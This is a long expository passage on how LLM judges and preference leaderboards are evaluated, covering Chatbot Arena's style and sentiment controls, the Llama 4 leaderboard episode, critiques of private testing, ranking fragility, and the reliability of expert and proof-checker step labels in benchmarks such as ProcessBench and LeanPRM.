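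Length had a weight of 0.249, while lists, headers and bold text had weights between 0.019 and 0.031. If the rescaling puts each measure in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would win 56% of the time, equivalent to a lead of 43 points on the Arena scale. The same difference in lists would give a lead of about five points. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer answers contain more lists.

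The adjustment, called *style control*, changed the overall ranking considerably. Models whose scores are too close to separate share a rank.

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

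Style control can't separate voters' preference for length from their preference for qualities that come with it. An answer that includes its reasoning is longer than one that doesn't, and it may also be more accurate. The regression would then count some of the benefit of accuracy as an effect of length, which would lower the score of a model that reasons carefully. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and planned randomised trials to address it.

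Whether to remove the effect of style at all is also debatable, since someone who asks for a packing list is better served by a list than by a paragraph. The adjusted scores estimate how people would vote if both answers had the same length and layout. This is useful for comparing content, but it isn't what visitors were asked to judge.

Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added emoji counts and tone to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. After the adjustment, Grok-3 fell in the ranking and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. This analysis has the same weakness as the first, since cheerful replies may also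 be better answers.

Arena has since used the same technique to correct for other influences. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its ordinary chat sessions into battles partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports two biases in the resulting votes. Visitors favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression. In August 2025 Arena had stopped applying style control by default to its search leaderboard, because style affected votes differently there than in other tasks.

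### Polished answers that are wrong

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo compared people's overall ratings of answers with the specific errors that annotators marked. They found that factual accuracy had too little influence on the ratings. They then had models write answers that varied in assertiveness, and found that how assertive an answer sounded changed how many factual errors annotators believed it contained, even though the annotators had been asked to look for errors.

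In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had a language model write deliberately flawed answers, then asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Factual errors are harder to notice than short length or bad grammar because finding them requires knowledge or a search.

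Careful comparison also takes longer than most volunteers are likely to spend. Feng and colleagues timed 20 graduate-level researchers as they compared answers to 50 questions. The researchers averaged 7.3 minutes per pair when the answers came from models of very different strength, and 10.4 minutes when both came from the same model.

One alternative to preference votes is to use questions with known answers. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery, 2024) turns difficult existing tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding into pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect. The label records which answer is correct, not which one people prefer. The same model writes both answers in a pair, so a judge can't find the correct one by recognising a stronger model's style. JudgeBench has 350 pairs written by GPT models and 270 by Claude models, according to *Structured Multi-Criteria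 Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026), which uses the benchmark.

In 2024, many strong judges, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than chance on JudgeBench. Judges have improved greatly since then, according to scores from September 2026 in *JudgeProfile* (2026). The table gives the first of the two scores that the paper lists for each judge on each benchmark. Arena-Expert presumably contains votes on the prompts that Arena classes as expert-level.

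| Judge | JudgeBench | Arena-Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.5 | 59.0 |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 90.9 | 63.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89.6 | 62.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 88.3 | 66.4 |
| Qwen 3.5-27B | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 81.2 | 61.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.4 | 61.9 |

Kimi-K3 is the best of these judges at picking correct answers and the worst at predicting votes. The correlation between the two columns is 0.02, but seven judges are too few to establish that the skills are unrelated. The JudgeBench percentages are consistent with a test of only 154 pairs, which gives each a margin of error of about four to seven points. Still, the low scores on Arena-Expert can't be due to a general inability to compare answers. Either these judges haven't learned what visitors like, or visitors disagree so much that no judge could score much higher.

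JudgeBench's labels depend on whether the answer is right, so a solution can count as the better one even if it reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. A judge can also do well by solving the problem itself and choosing the response that matches its own answer. Many requests, such as one for a wedding speech, have no correct answer to check, so they can't be labeled this way.

Arena has also begun to supplement votes with other evidence. Since June 2026, it has ranked agents partly by what happens during a task, including how often users download the resulting files or express disapproval. Some of these measures depend on model judges, which also need to be checked. In October, Arena began using a language model to detect failed commands, because the simple rules it had used before flagged some successful commands as failures and missed some real errors.

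### Who votes, and on what

A vote's meaning also depends on the request. Arena's category for expert-level prompts, introduced in November 2025, contains only 5.5% of all prompts, and its broader "hard" category contains about a third. In their 2024 paper, Chiang and colleagues identified poetry and film recommendations as among the most common topics, and taste matters more than accuracy in both. An overall win rate is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do in a law office or a laboratory.

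Arena's own decisions also affect the mix, so a model's score can change even if the model stays the same. Arena limits how many votes it counts on very frequent prompts, and this filter removed about 10% of all votes after Arena tightened it in July 2025. It also excludes conversations in which visitors try to identify the model, which make up less than 4% of the total. Since May 2026, it has counted battles from ordinary chat sessions, which contain longer and harder prompts and more coding. The voters in these battles came to use a chatbot rather than to compare two.

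When each comparison gets only one vote, we cannot distinguish indifference from disagreement. Suppose model A beats model B in 54% of votes. Every visitor might slightly prefer A. Or 60% of visitors might be programmers, who choose A 70% of the time, and the other 40% writers, who choose B 70% of the time, which also gives A 54% (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). A judge that always favoured A would agree with 54% of votes in both cases, but in the second it would be a poor guide for writers.

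Votes by the same person can help reveal such groups. Separate rankings for 115 active Chatbot Arena users differ sharply from the overall leaderboard. Some of the difference must be chance, because even active users cast few votes compared with the number of models, and samples that small would produce different rankings for two people with identical tastes. The result suggests that the overall ranking is a poor guide to what a particular person wants, but it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to taste.

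Repeated votes on the same comparison would be better evidence. Arena first collected them through its video leaderboards, launched in August 2025, which let Discord users vote on videos that others had requested. In March 2026 Arena limited voting to the person who wrote the prompt. That person knows best what they wanted, but the change removed Arena's most direct way to measure disagreement between voters.

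Feng and colleagues tested whether people's choices fit any ranking. If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking fits. Six answers make 15 pairs, or 30 verdicts if people see each pair in both orders. On complex tasks, an average of 6.5 verdicts had to change for the full set to fit a ranking. A judge that ranked the six answers perfectly would therefore disagree with many of these verdicts.

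### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, a version of Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick model reached second place on the LMArena leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users who tried the public release soon noticed it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the leaderboard version. Meta had submitted a different model, labelled "Experimental" and tuned for conversation.

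In a statement reproduced on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised its experimental Llama 4 model for human preference. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to test the public version and updated its policies. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had correctly labelled this one as experimental. But Meta had not mentioned that the score didn't apply to the model people could download.

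AINews reported that the public version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when LMArena tested it. The experimental version also did worse when LMArena adjusted for tone and emoji. The two versions may differ in more than style, so the comparison isn't a controlled test, but it illustrates how much a developer can gain by tuning a model for voters.

### Private testing and unequal data

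Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published a much broader critique, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which analysed 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of Cohere's models less often than its competitors.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that developers could test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena under false names and publish only one score. It counted 27 versions tested this way by Meta between January and March 2025, ten by Google and none by universities. Scores contain random error, so if a developer publishes only its highest score, that score will usually be too high, even if all the versions are equally good.

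How much this inflates scores is disputed. In one simulation, Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points for ten versions, but elsewhere in the paper they give about 50 points for 20. LMArena correctly objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these numbers depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 20 is 1.87, so the two figures imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points.

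LMArena itself estimates that testing 50 versions of a model with 3,000 votes each and releasing the one that scores highest raises the score by about 11 points. This is plausible if the versions are equally good. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about six points, so the highest of 50 scores would be about 14 points too high on average. New votes after release reduce this error, and another 3,000 would halve it. But an 11-point gain could still change the order of leading models.

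Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlap, and a gap this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The experiment shows that a developer could gain from luck alone, but not that the site's scores are less accurate than stated. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap that would rarely occur by chance.

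If versions really do differ, choosing the one visitors like best gives them a model they like better, and its high score is accurate. LMArena considers this a benefit of testing, but whether it is depends on why the version won. A version that explains things more clearly is an improvement, but one that mainly flatters people will also win more votes, and a judge tested on those votes will then get credit for preferring flattery.

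The second complaint concerns access to data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google received 20.4% and 19.2% of the site's data. On some days, a single model from either company appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for the start-up Reka. LMArena said that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also said that the paper put open models at 8.8% of the total, when the true share was 40.9%. Most of this difference comes from how "open" is defined. The paper's figure of about 9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding the 29.7% it gives for models with downloadable weights brings the total to 38.6%.

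Singh and colleagues tested the value of Arena data by fine-tuning a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for its performance on other tasks. LMArena objected that Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as its judge, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain with human voters. This fairly limits the claim about the leaderboard, but the result is still worrying for anyone who relies on language model judges, because the large improvement in the judge's ratings mostly didn't carry over to other tests.

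The third complaint is that the site had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models while officially listing only 47 as retired. Nearly two thirds of the 205 were open models. A retired model's votes come from an older mix of prompts and opponents, which makes its score harder to compare with those of current models.

### The platform's new rules

Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score, including those from private tests, and limiting each developer to a fixed number of private versions, such as three at a time. They also wanted fairer sampling and a complete list of retired models.

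LMArena adopted some of this. In May 2025, it introduced a "provisional" label for models whose developers had tested more than ten versions in parallel (LMArena, 2025). The label would stay until the model had 2,000 new votes. LMArena also promised to list retired models publicly from June. In September, it replaced the label with "preliminary", which applies to any model tested anonymously before its release. That month, it also began removing votes from users whose voting patterns looked statistically abnormal.

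The rules now also address what happened with Llama 4. Under the April version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer who wants a score published before a model's general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard. That version still let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's replies. The current policy no longer mentions this option, and it requires developers to keep a listed model available for at least 30 days.

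Developers may still test several versions privately, with results that Arena shares only with them, and release the most popular one. The written confirmation only prevents them from releasing a different model from the one that earned the score. New votes correct for luck in the winning score, but not for the developer having chosen a model that suits Arena's voters.

### How few votes decide a rank

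Even without private testing, the top of a leaderboard can depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every set would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models. They then removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores exactly, so every change they report is real, though the method may miss smaller sets.

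| Source of the votes | Total votes | Removed votes that change the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 |
| WebDev Arena (web pages) | 10,501 | 18 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 92 |

On Chatbot Arena, both votes were unexpected losses by GPT-4-1106-preview, one to Vicuna-13B, ranked 43rd, and one to another small model, ranked 45th. Removing them moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of a newer version of GPT-4. Unexpected results affect a Bradley–Terry score more than expected ones.

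The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the two leaders were practically tied and almost any small change could have reversed their order. GPT-4-1106-preview had more than 5,000 comparisons with a clear winner, and a rough calculation suggests that removing one such loss raises its score by only about 0.15 points. The two leaders must therefore have been within about a third of a point of each other, which corresponds to a win rate of 50.04%.

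Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more stable because it used expert voters and carefully written questions. The gap between the top models probably matters too, since MT-Bench has only six models and GPT-4 had a clear lead over Claude. Replacing human voters with language model judges didn't reliably make the rankings more stable. With a language model's verdicts, changing the top-ranked model took removing nine of 49,938 verdicts on Chatbot Arena and 40 of 2,400 on MT-Bench.

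Near-ties are also common outside text. Wilson Lee found win rates within ten points of 50% in 14% of comparisons between image generators and 41% of those between coding models, even though the coding platform let voters see the results of running the code.

Arena reports confidence intervals and lets models with overlapping intervals share a rank. In July 2025 it changed how it weights battles, which widened the intervals and produced more ties. Using intervals helps, but Huang and colleagues also found cases where a model lost its place as sole leader in an interval-based ranking after a few votes were removed. Careless voting adds to the uncertainty. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier case study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Research has also shown that deliberate vote manipulation can distort the top rankings.

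When researchers compare a judge's ranking of solvers with Arena's, they should not count it as an error if the judge reverses two solvers that the votes can't separate. A rank correlation that ignores the confidence intervals counts these reversals as errors.

### Judges that share the voters' tastes

When judges are scored by their agreement with preference votes, a judge that repeats the voters' mistakes can outscore one that is always right. This can happen just because the judge and the voters both favour longer answers. As a simplified example, suppose voters choose the longer answer in all of 1,000 comparisons. In 600 of them, both answers are equally accurate. In the other 400, only one answer is correct, and it is the longer one half of the time. A judge that always picks the longer answer agrees with all 1,000 votes. A judge that picks the correct answer when there is only one,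 and otherwise the longer, agrees with 800.

| Judge | Agreement with votes | Correct choices when only one answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 50% |
| Checks for correctness first | 80% | 100% |

Real voters are far less extreme, but whenever they favour length for its own sake, their votes give the first judge too much credit.

Some methods for removing bias from judges build this problem into their definitions. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats bias as a systematic gap between a judge's confidence and people's actual choices within some group of comparisons. For a group g and a range of confidence levels I, the gap is

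|E[Y − f(X) | g, f(X) in I]|,

where Y is 1 if the person chose the first answer and f(X) is the judge's stated probability of that choice. The bias for the group is the largest such gap across the ranges. Suppose visitors choose the longer answer in 65% of a group of comparisons, although the two answers are equally good on average. A judge that gives the longer answer a 65% chance every time has no bias by this definition. One that ignores length and gives it 50% has a bias of 15 points, and the correction would teach it to favour length. This is appropriate if the goal is to predict votes, as it is in that paper. It would be a mistake to conclude that the corrected judge assesses quality without bias.

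Training judges on released votes makes the problem worse. The public releases contain well over 200,000 votes, and some judges may have been trained on the same votes that researchers later test them on. Holding back some votes for the test prevents simple memorisation, but those votes reflect the same tastes and involve the same models as the rest. A judge could learn to recognise the style of models that usually win, then pick their answers without assessing them. Leaving out all votes on the model under evaluation, as Zhou and colleagues did, guards against this.

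Developers use judges to train solvers, so solvers can pick up the same preferences. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared the preferences of model judges with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following, and found no correlation. A developer who relied on such a judge could see its scores rise steadily without any improvement on those measures.

Feng and colleagues' consistency tests need no human labels, so voters' tastes don't affect them. Across 13 judges, the results correlated at about 0.8 with scores on a difficult part of LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is correct and the other only looks appealing. Inconsistency is therefore a useful warning sign, but consistency tests can't replace labels, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would give the same verdict in either order and produce a perfectly consistent ranking.

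## Re-annotation and controlled experiments on step labels

Experts often disagree about where the false equation is, even though an equation's truth doesn't depend on who reads it.

### Disagreement among ProcessBench's annotators

Zheng and colleagues kept a solution once three annotators had given the same answer. They report how often the first three annotators all agreed on the solutions they kept.

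| Dataset | First three agreed, flawed solutions | First three agreed, sound solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

On flawed Omni-MATH solutions, the first three experts agreed less than half the time, and more than a quarter of these solutions needed a fifth expert. These rates exclude the roughly 30% of solutions that never got three matching answers. If those count as disagreements, the first three experts agreed on about 46% of all the solutions they read.

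The discarded solutions were probably much harder to label than the rest. If all flawed Omni-MATH solutions were equally hard to label and no two experts ever marked the same wrong step, the 47.8% rate would mean that each expert named the right step about 76% of the time. Five experts would then fail to settle only about 10% of the solutions. They actually failed on about 30% across the whole benchmark, which includes much easier problems.

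Discarding the hardest cases makes the remaining labels look more reliable than expert labels usually are, and it makes judges look more accurate. Suppose experts settled 70% of a solver's solutions, and a judge is right on 85% of those and 50% of the rest. It scores 85% on the benchmark but would be right on only 74.5% of the solver's full output. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discards could bias the mix of problems, but point out that these solutions may have been too hard for their annotators. If so, keeping them would have meant guessing at the labels.

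They also warn that some of the remaining labels may be wrong, especially on olympiad problems. Overlooked errors are the most likely to survive, because annotators who wrongly object to a step may each choose a different one, while annotators who overlook an error all answer that there is none. Suppose each of five experts has a 60% chance of overlooking a subtle error and otherwise marks it correctly. At least three will always agree, so the solution stays in the benchmark, and its label will be wrong 68% of the time. High agreement that a solution has no errors is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

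### A physics study with two sets of labels

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, September 2026) measured how much experts agreed about solutions by much stronger solvers. The study used physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions with reference answers. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 questions in numbered steps, which gave 237 solutions with no planted errors.

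They had first reviewed 99 questions closely and found that 16 of the reference answers were wrong or physically impossible. They corrected the answers to 14 of the 79 questions they kept and dropped questions with more than one defensible answer. One of the dropped questions, on metal fatigue, depends on an assumed number of load cycles. The reference answer uses ten million, but one million is just as standard, so a solver could lose credit without making a reasoning mistake.

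In a pilot, six annotators independently labelled 18 solutions after watching a training video. Pairs of annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 85.9% on whether the solution contained an error. They agreed on the exact step only 43.4% of the time, or 64.3% if answers one step apart count as a match.

For the main set, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237, answering objections from GPT-5.5 before giving a final verdict. The physicists and the models agreed 79.3% of the time on whether a solution they had both labelled contained an error. When both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% by chance. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. In the final labelling, 130 of the 237 solutions are sound, 83 are flawed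 and have wrong answers, and 24 have right answers but an error in the reasoning.

### Judges that see the answer

Yeadon and colleagues used these labels to test whether a reference answer helps a judge check reasoning. Eight judges looked for the first error in each solution, with and without the reference answer. The table gives their average *balanced accuracy*, on which guessing scores 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of flawed solutions that a judge flags and the share of sound solutions that it accepts.

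| Information given to the judge | Balanced accuracy | Flawed solutions with the exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and solution only | 0.637 | 26.1% |
| Also the reference answer, described as unverified | 0.712 | 29.1% |
| Also the reference answer, described as correct | 0.796 | 37.9% |

Giving judges the correct answer helped them flag flawed solutions only when the solution's answer was wrong. The share of those solutions flagged rose by 30 percentage points. For the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers, the share fell by 8 points (95% confidence interval −20 to +3). The prompt had included a warning that a correct answer does not guarantee sound reasoning.

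A program that only compared final answers would have a balanced accuracy of 0.888 on this set, higher than the judges' average even when they saw the correct answer. Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance without the correct answer, but when given it, the model flagged 96.2% of the solutions with wrong final answers, close to Claude Fable 5's 98.8%.

Yeadon and colleagues then changed the reference answer but not the solutions. For 82 flawed solutions, they gave seven judges the solution's own wrong answer and described it as correct. The share of solutions flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no reference answer. Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the solutions when it had no reference answer and 19.2% when it had the false one.

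In 177 cases, a judge found the exact first error without seeing an answer. The same judge accepted 98 of these solutions when it saw the false answer, and two when it saw the true answer.

In the reverse test, the researchers paired each of 50 sound solutions with a false answer that contradicted it. The share of solutions that the judges flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the new objections, the judges blamed a step before the conclusion, even though none of these steps was labeled as an error.

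Yeadon and colleagues note that it is not unreasonable for a judge to rely on an answer described as correct. But its score then measures both checking the argument and comparing conclusions. They recommend that benchmarks include a test without the answer and report results separately for right and wrong final answers.

The finding about errors behind right answers is based on 24 solutions, and the lead author settled the label for 16 of them. Most of these errors were harmless. Eight occurred in an abandoned attempt or were later corrected, seven concerned side claims, and seven were slips that didn't affect the result. Only two solutions reached the right answer without a valid argument. In one, the question was whether fitting a mute to a violin raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The solver argued that the amplitude falls and answered "down", which is right because the added mass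 also lowers the frequency. The answer-swapping test is more reliable, since it depends mainly on whether the final answers were right, and the two sets of labels agreed on that 95.6% of the time.

### Reference solutions and ProcessBench's labels

Zheng and colleagues gave ProcessBench's annotators the reference solutions, so knowing the answer may have influenced their labels too. Annotators know a solution contains an error when its final answer is wrong, but they have less reason to keep looking for one when the answer matches the reference. If they often missed errors for this reason, ProcessBench's count of 521 flawed solutions with right answers is too low.

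However, Yeadon and colleagues tested language models, and nobody appears to have tested ProcessBench's annotators with and without the reference solutions. Those annotators had instructions to verify every step, and they found errors in 31% of the solutions with right answers, so they weren't just comparing final answers. A worked solution gives an annotator more help than an answer alone, because it includes intermediate results to check against. The physics labels have the same weakness, since the people and models who made them could also see the reference answers.

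A judge can score high on ProcessBench while relying on the final answer. One that accepted every solution with a right final answer and located the first error perfectly in all the others would miss the error in all 521 flawed solutions that reach a right answer. Its average score would still be 88.8, higher than o1-mini's 87.9. Developers therefore need to report accuracy on those 521 solutions separately, as Zhang and colleagues at Qwen did.

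### Ambiguity in the first error

Some disagreements between experts come from the task itself, including how a solution is divided into steps. In the cosine solution, a single paragraph states that cosine is symmetric about 180° and concludes that cos θ = cos(180° − θ). The first claim is true, since cos(180° + x) = cos(180° − x), but a reader might take it to mean the false identity that follows. Both annotators give the paragraph the same label because it is a single step, but if it were split in two, one could mark the error in the first step and the other in the second.

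Yeadon and colleagues often found that two neighbouring steps were both defensible as the first error, but this ambiguity doesn't explain most of the judges' mistakes. When the judges didn't have the reference answer, accepting flags within one step of the labelled error raised their success rate by 11 points. The same allowance would have raised the success rate of randomly placed flags by almost 14 points.

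Benchmarks also differ on whether a missing justification is an error. If a solution uses a true lemma without proving it, ProcessBench annotators mark an error only if the omission affects the solution's validity. In the physics study, a plausible but unsupported claim is an error only if it is false. Pandit and colleagues, who built Hard2Verify, count the unproved lemma as an error because olympiad graders expect each step to be supported.

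In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of how much this rule matters. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B to judge solutions, once with PRM800K's human labels and once with their own. Their labels come from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and mark the first unjustified step as wrong. The last two columns show balanced accuracy on whole solutions, as percentages. IMO-GradingBench contains human-graded olympiad proofs.

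| Judge | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 74.3 | 37.1 | 53.8 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 83.0 | 63.1 | 57.0 |
| Trained on LeanPRM | 74.9 | 72.8 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 85.5 | 83.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 85.4 |

The judge trained on Lean's labels did better on both sets of difficult proofs but eight points worse on ProcessBench. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think most of that shortfall comes from the different rules about justification. During a longer training run, the number of ProcessBench solutions in which the judge flagged an earlier step than the labelled one rose from 158 to 379. This fits their explanation, but the training data also changed during the run, and nobody has checked whether the steps flagged early contain real gaps.

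Abandoned attempts cause similar trouble. In the physics pilot, they were the largest source of disagreement that came up in discussion. Yeadon and colleagues decided not to count trying an unsuitable method as an error, but to count a false claim made along the way, even if the solver later corrects it.

Yang, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond the First Error* that step labels should also credit corrections. They label a step wrong if it builds on a mistake, and right if it fixes the mistake or starts a new, valid approach. They tested process reward models on solutions with right final answers. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of those in which the solver had corrected itself, while Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B accepted 79% and 27%. Yang and colleagues count rejections of self-corrected solutions as mistakes, but on the first-error task, reporting an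 error in these solutions is correct. As solvers correct themselves more often, the choice of rule will affect more of the labels.

### Relabelling and training on public problems

No one seems to have published an independent relabelling of ProcessBench or PRM800K, so the share of wrong labels in either is unknown. A study of a different task suggests which mistakes a second reading would find. For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts relabelled existing data without seeing the original labels, then discussed their disagreements. In 69.3% of the labels they changed, they had at first missed a contradiction. Experts who check mathematics may be just as likely to miss an error on a first reading.

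Judges' verdicts can help annotators choose which items to reread. The annotators for *RankJudge* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with planted flaws, began with the items that nearly all judges got wrong or on which they split evenly. This saves time, but rereading only the items on which judges contradict the labels can't reveal the mistakes that judges and annotators share. It also tends to raise the judges' scores, because every corrected label turns a judge's apparent mistake into a correct verdict. An audit should therefore include a random sample of the other items.

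Judges may also have seen ProcessBench's problems in training, since the problems and their answers are public. A judge that remembers an answer, much like one that sees it in the prompt, can recognise a wrong conclusion more easily without being better at reading the argument. When training a reward model on PRM800K, Zheng and colleagues removed examples whose problems also appear in ProcessBench. Developers of other judges may not have done the same.

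Contamination is less likely with Hard2Verify, because its problems are recent and mostly open-ended. The steep drop in scores between the two benchmarks could be due to contamination, but it could also be because Hard2Verify's problems are much harder.

The results from Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues show that a judge can score much higher on material that resembles its training data, even without memorising any of it. After training on PRM800K, their 4-billion-parameter model came within two points of Claude Fable 5.1 on ProcessBench, but on IMO-GradingBench it was 28 points behind and not far above chance. The researchers note that ProcessBench's short solutions resemble those in PRM800K. High scores on ProcessBench may therefore partly reflect familiarity with that kind of solution and its labelling rules.

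### When judges outperform the annotators

The four commercial models that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested also scored below o1-mini on ProcessBench. Part of the gap may come from the prompt, which required a verdict on every step, and part from real errors that the annotators missed.

As a judge improves, label errors cause a larger share of its disagreements with the labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and the judge is right on all 50 of those solutions. If it makes 150 mistakes on the other 950, it disagrees with 200 labels, a quarter of which are wrong. If it improves and makes only 25 mistakes there, it disagrees with 75 labels, two thirds of which are wrong. Checking the disagreements is then more useful for correcting the benchmark than for finding the judge's weaknesses.

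Some judges may already be close to this point. In the physics study, Fable 5 judged whether each solution contained an error without seeing the answer, and its verdicts matched the final labels about 85% of the time, about as often as the annotators in the pilot agreed with each other. The comparison is rough because the pilot used different solutions and Fable 5 had helped with about three of the disputed labels. The result doesn't establish that Fable 5 is better than a physicist, but it means a disagreement between the two is no longer strong evidence against the judge.

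A label may be correct even when all the judges reject it. On 26 of the 200 proofs in the LeanPRM test set, all four commercial models disagreed with the label. One of these proofs makes 19 statements and stops before its conclusion. The last step is labelled wrong because the proof is unfinished, but all four models accepted every step. They may have checked each statement correctly and still missed that the theorem had not been proved. An expert would have to read the proof and know the labelling rule to decide whether the label is correct.

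### Adjudication between people and models

Having someone examine each disagreement instead of counting votes can improve labels. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of false statements in medical answers, fact-checkers and a model judge proposed possible errors, and a separate adjudicator decided which were real. This could catch errors that only one reader notices. On ProcessBench, three annotators who overlook a subtle mistake outvote one who spots it, however good that annotator's reason. An adjudicator would consider the objection, but would still miss any error that nobody proposed.

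Sun and colleagues discarded half as large a share of solutions for LSR-Ben as Zheng and colleagues did for ProcessBench. This may be because annotators who disagreed could answer each other's objections, but the benchmarks also cover different subjects. Discussion can correct oversights, but it also lets a confident annotator persuade the others of something false, so agreement after discussion is weaker evidence than agreement between people who worked separately.

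Showing annotators a model's suggestions creates a similar problem. Fan and colleagues showed the annotators for AgentProcessBench labels from three models, and the annotators agreed with each other on 89.1% of steps. The final labels matched each model's only 67% to 72% of the time, which Fan and colleagues interpret as evidence that the annotators judged independently. But the annotators could have rejected the models' obvious mistakes and still followed their suggestions on difficult steps. Because both annotators of a step saw the same suggestions, following them would also raise agreement. A comparison group labelling the same steps without suggestions could measure the effect.

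Some benchmarks leave most of the labelling to models. For *ToolPRMBench* (2026), which tests judges on agents' actions, three models voted on each item and people checked some of the split decisions. In a random sample of 100 items that the models had verified, people agreed with the models on 96%. This suggests that most of the verified labels are right, but a sample this small can easily miss a rare type of error that all three models make.

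### Planted errors

Researchers can insert errors into solutions instead of searching for them. *PRMBench* has 83,456 step labels, far more than experts could affordably produce from scratch, because its makers knew what they had changed in each solution.

Pandit and colleagues point out that planted errors may be unnatural. A planted error can clash with the text around it, while a solver's own mistake usually fits the rest of its argument, so a judge could learn to detect the clash without checking the mathematics.

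Planted errors also need checking. The original solution may already contain a mistake, in which case the planted one isn't the first. The model that plants the error may also make a harmless change, or introduce a second flaw. In *RankJudge*, annotators accept a pair of conversations as clean only if it has no important flaw besides the planted one.

### Labels from a proof checker

A proof checker can label steps without relying on anyone's reading of the argument. For LeanPRM, Claude models wrote proofs in numbered steps, pairing each sentence of ordinary mathematics with a line of Lean code. They got no feedback from Lean, so their mistakes remained in the text. If every line then passed Lean's check and a second model confirmed that the sentences matched the code, all the steps counted as correct. Otherwise, the first step that failed and every later step counted as wrong.

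A line of Lean code can fail even when the mathematics is right, for example because it calls the wrong command. The second model therefore also classified each failure as mathematical or syntactic, and had one attempt to repair the syntax. The finished collection has 10,634 proofs and about 152,000 labelled steps, with no human annotation.

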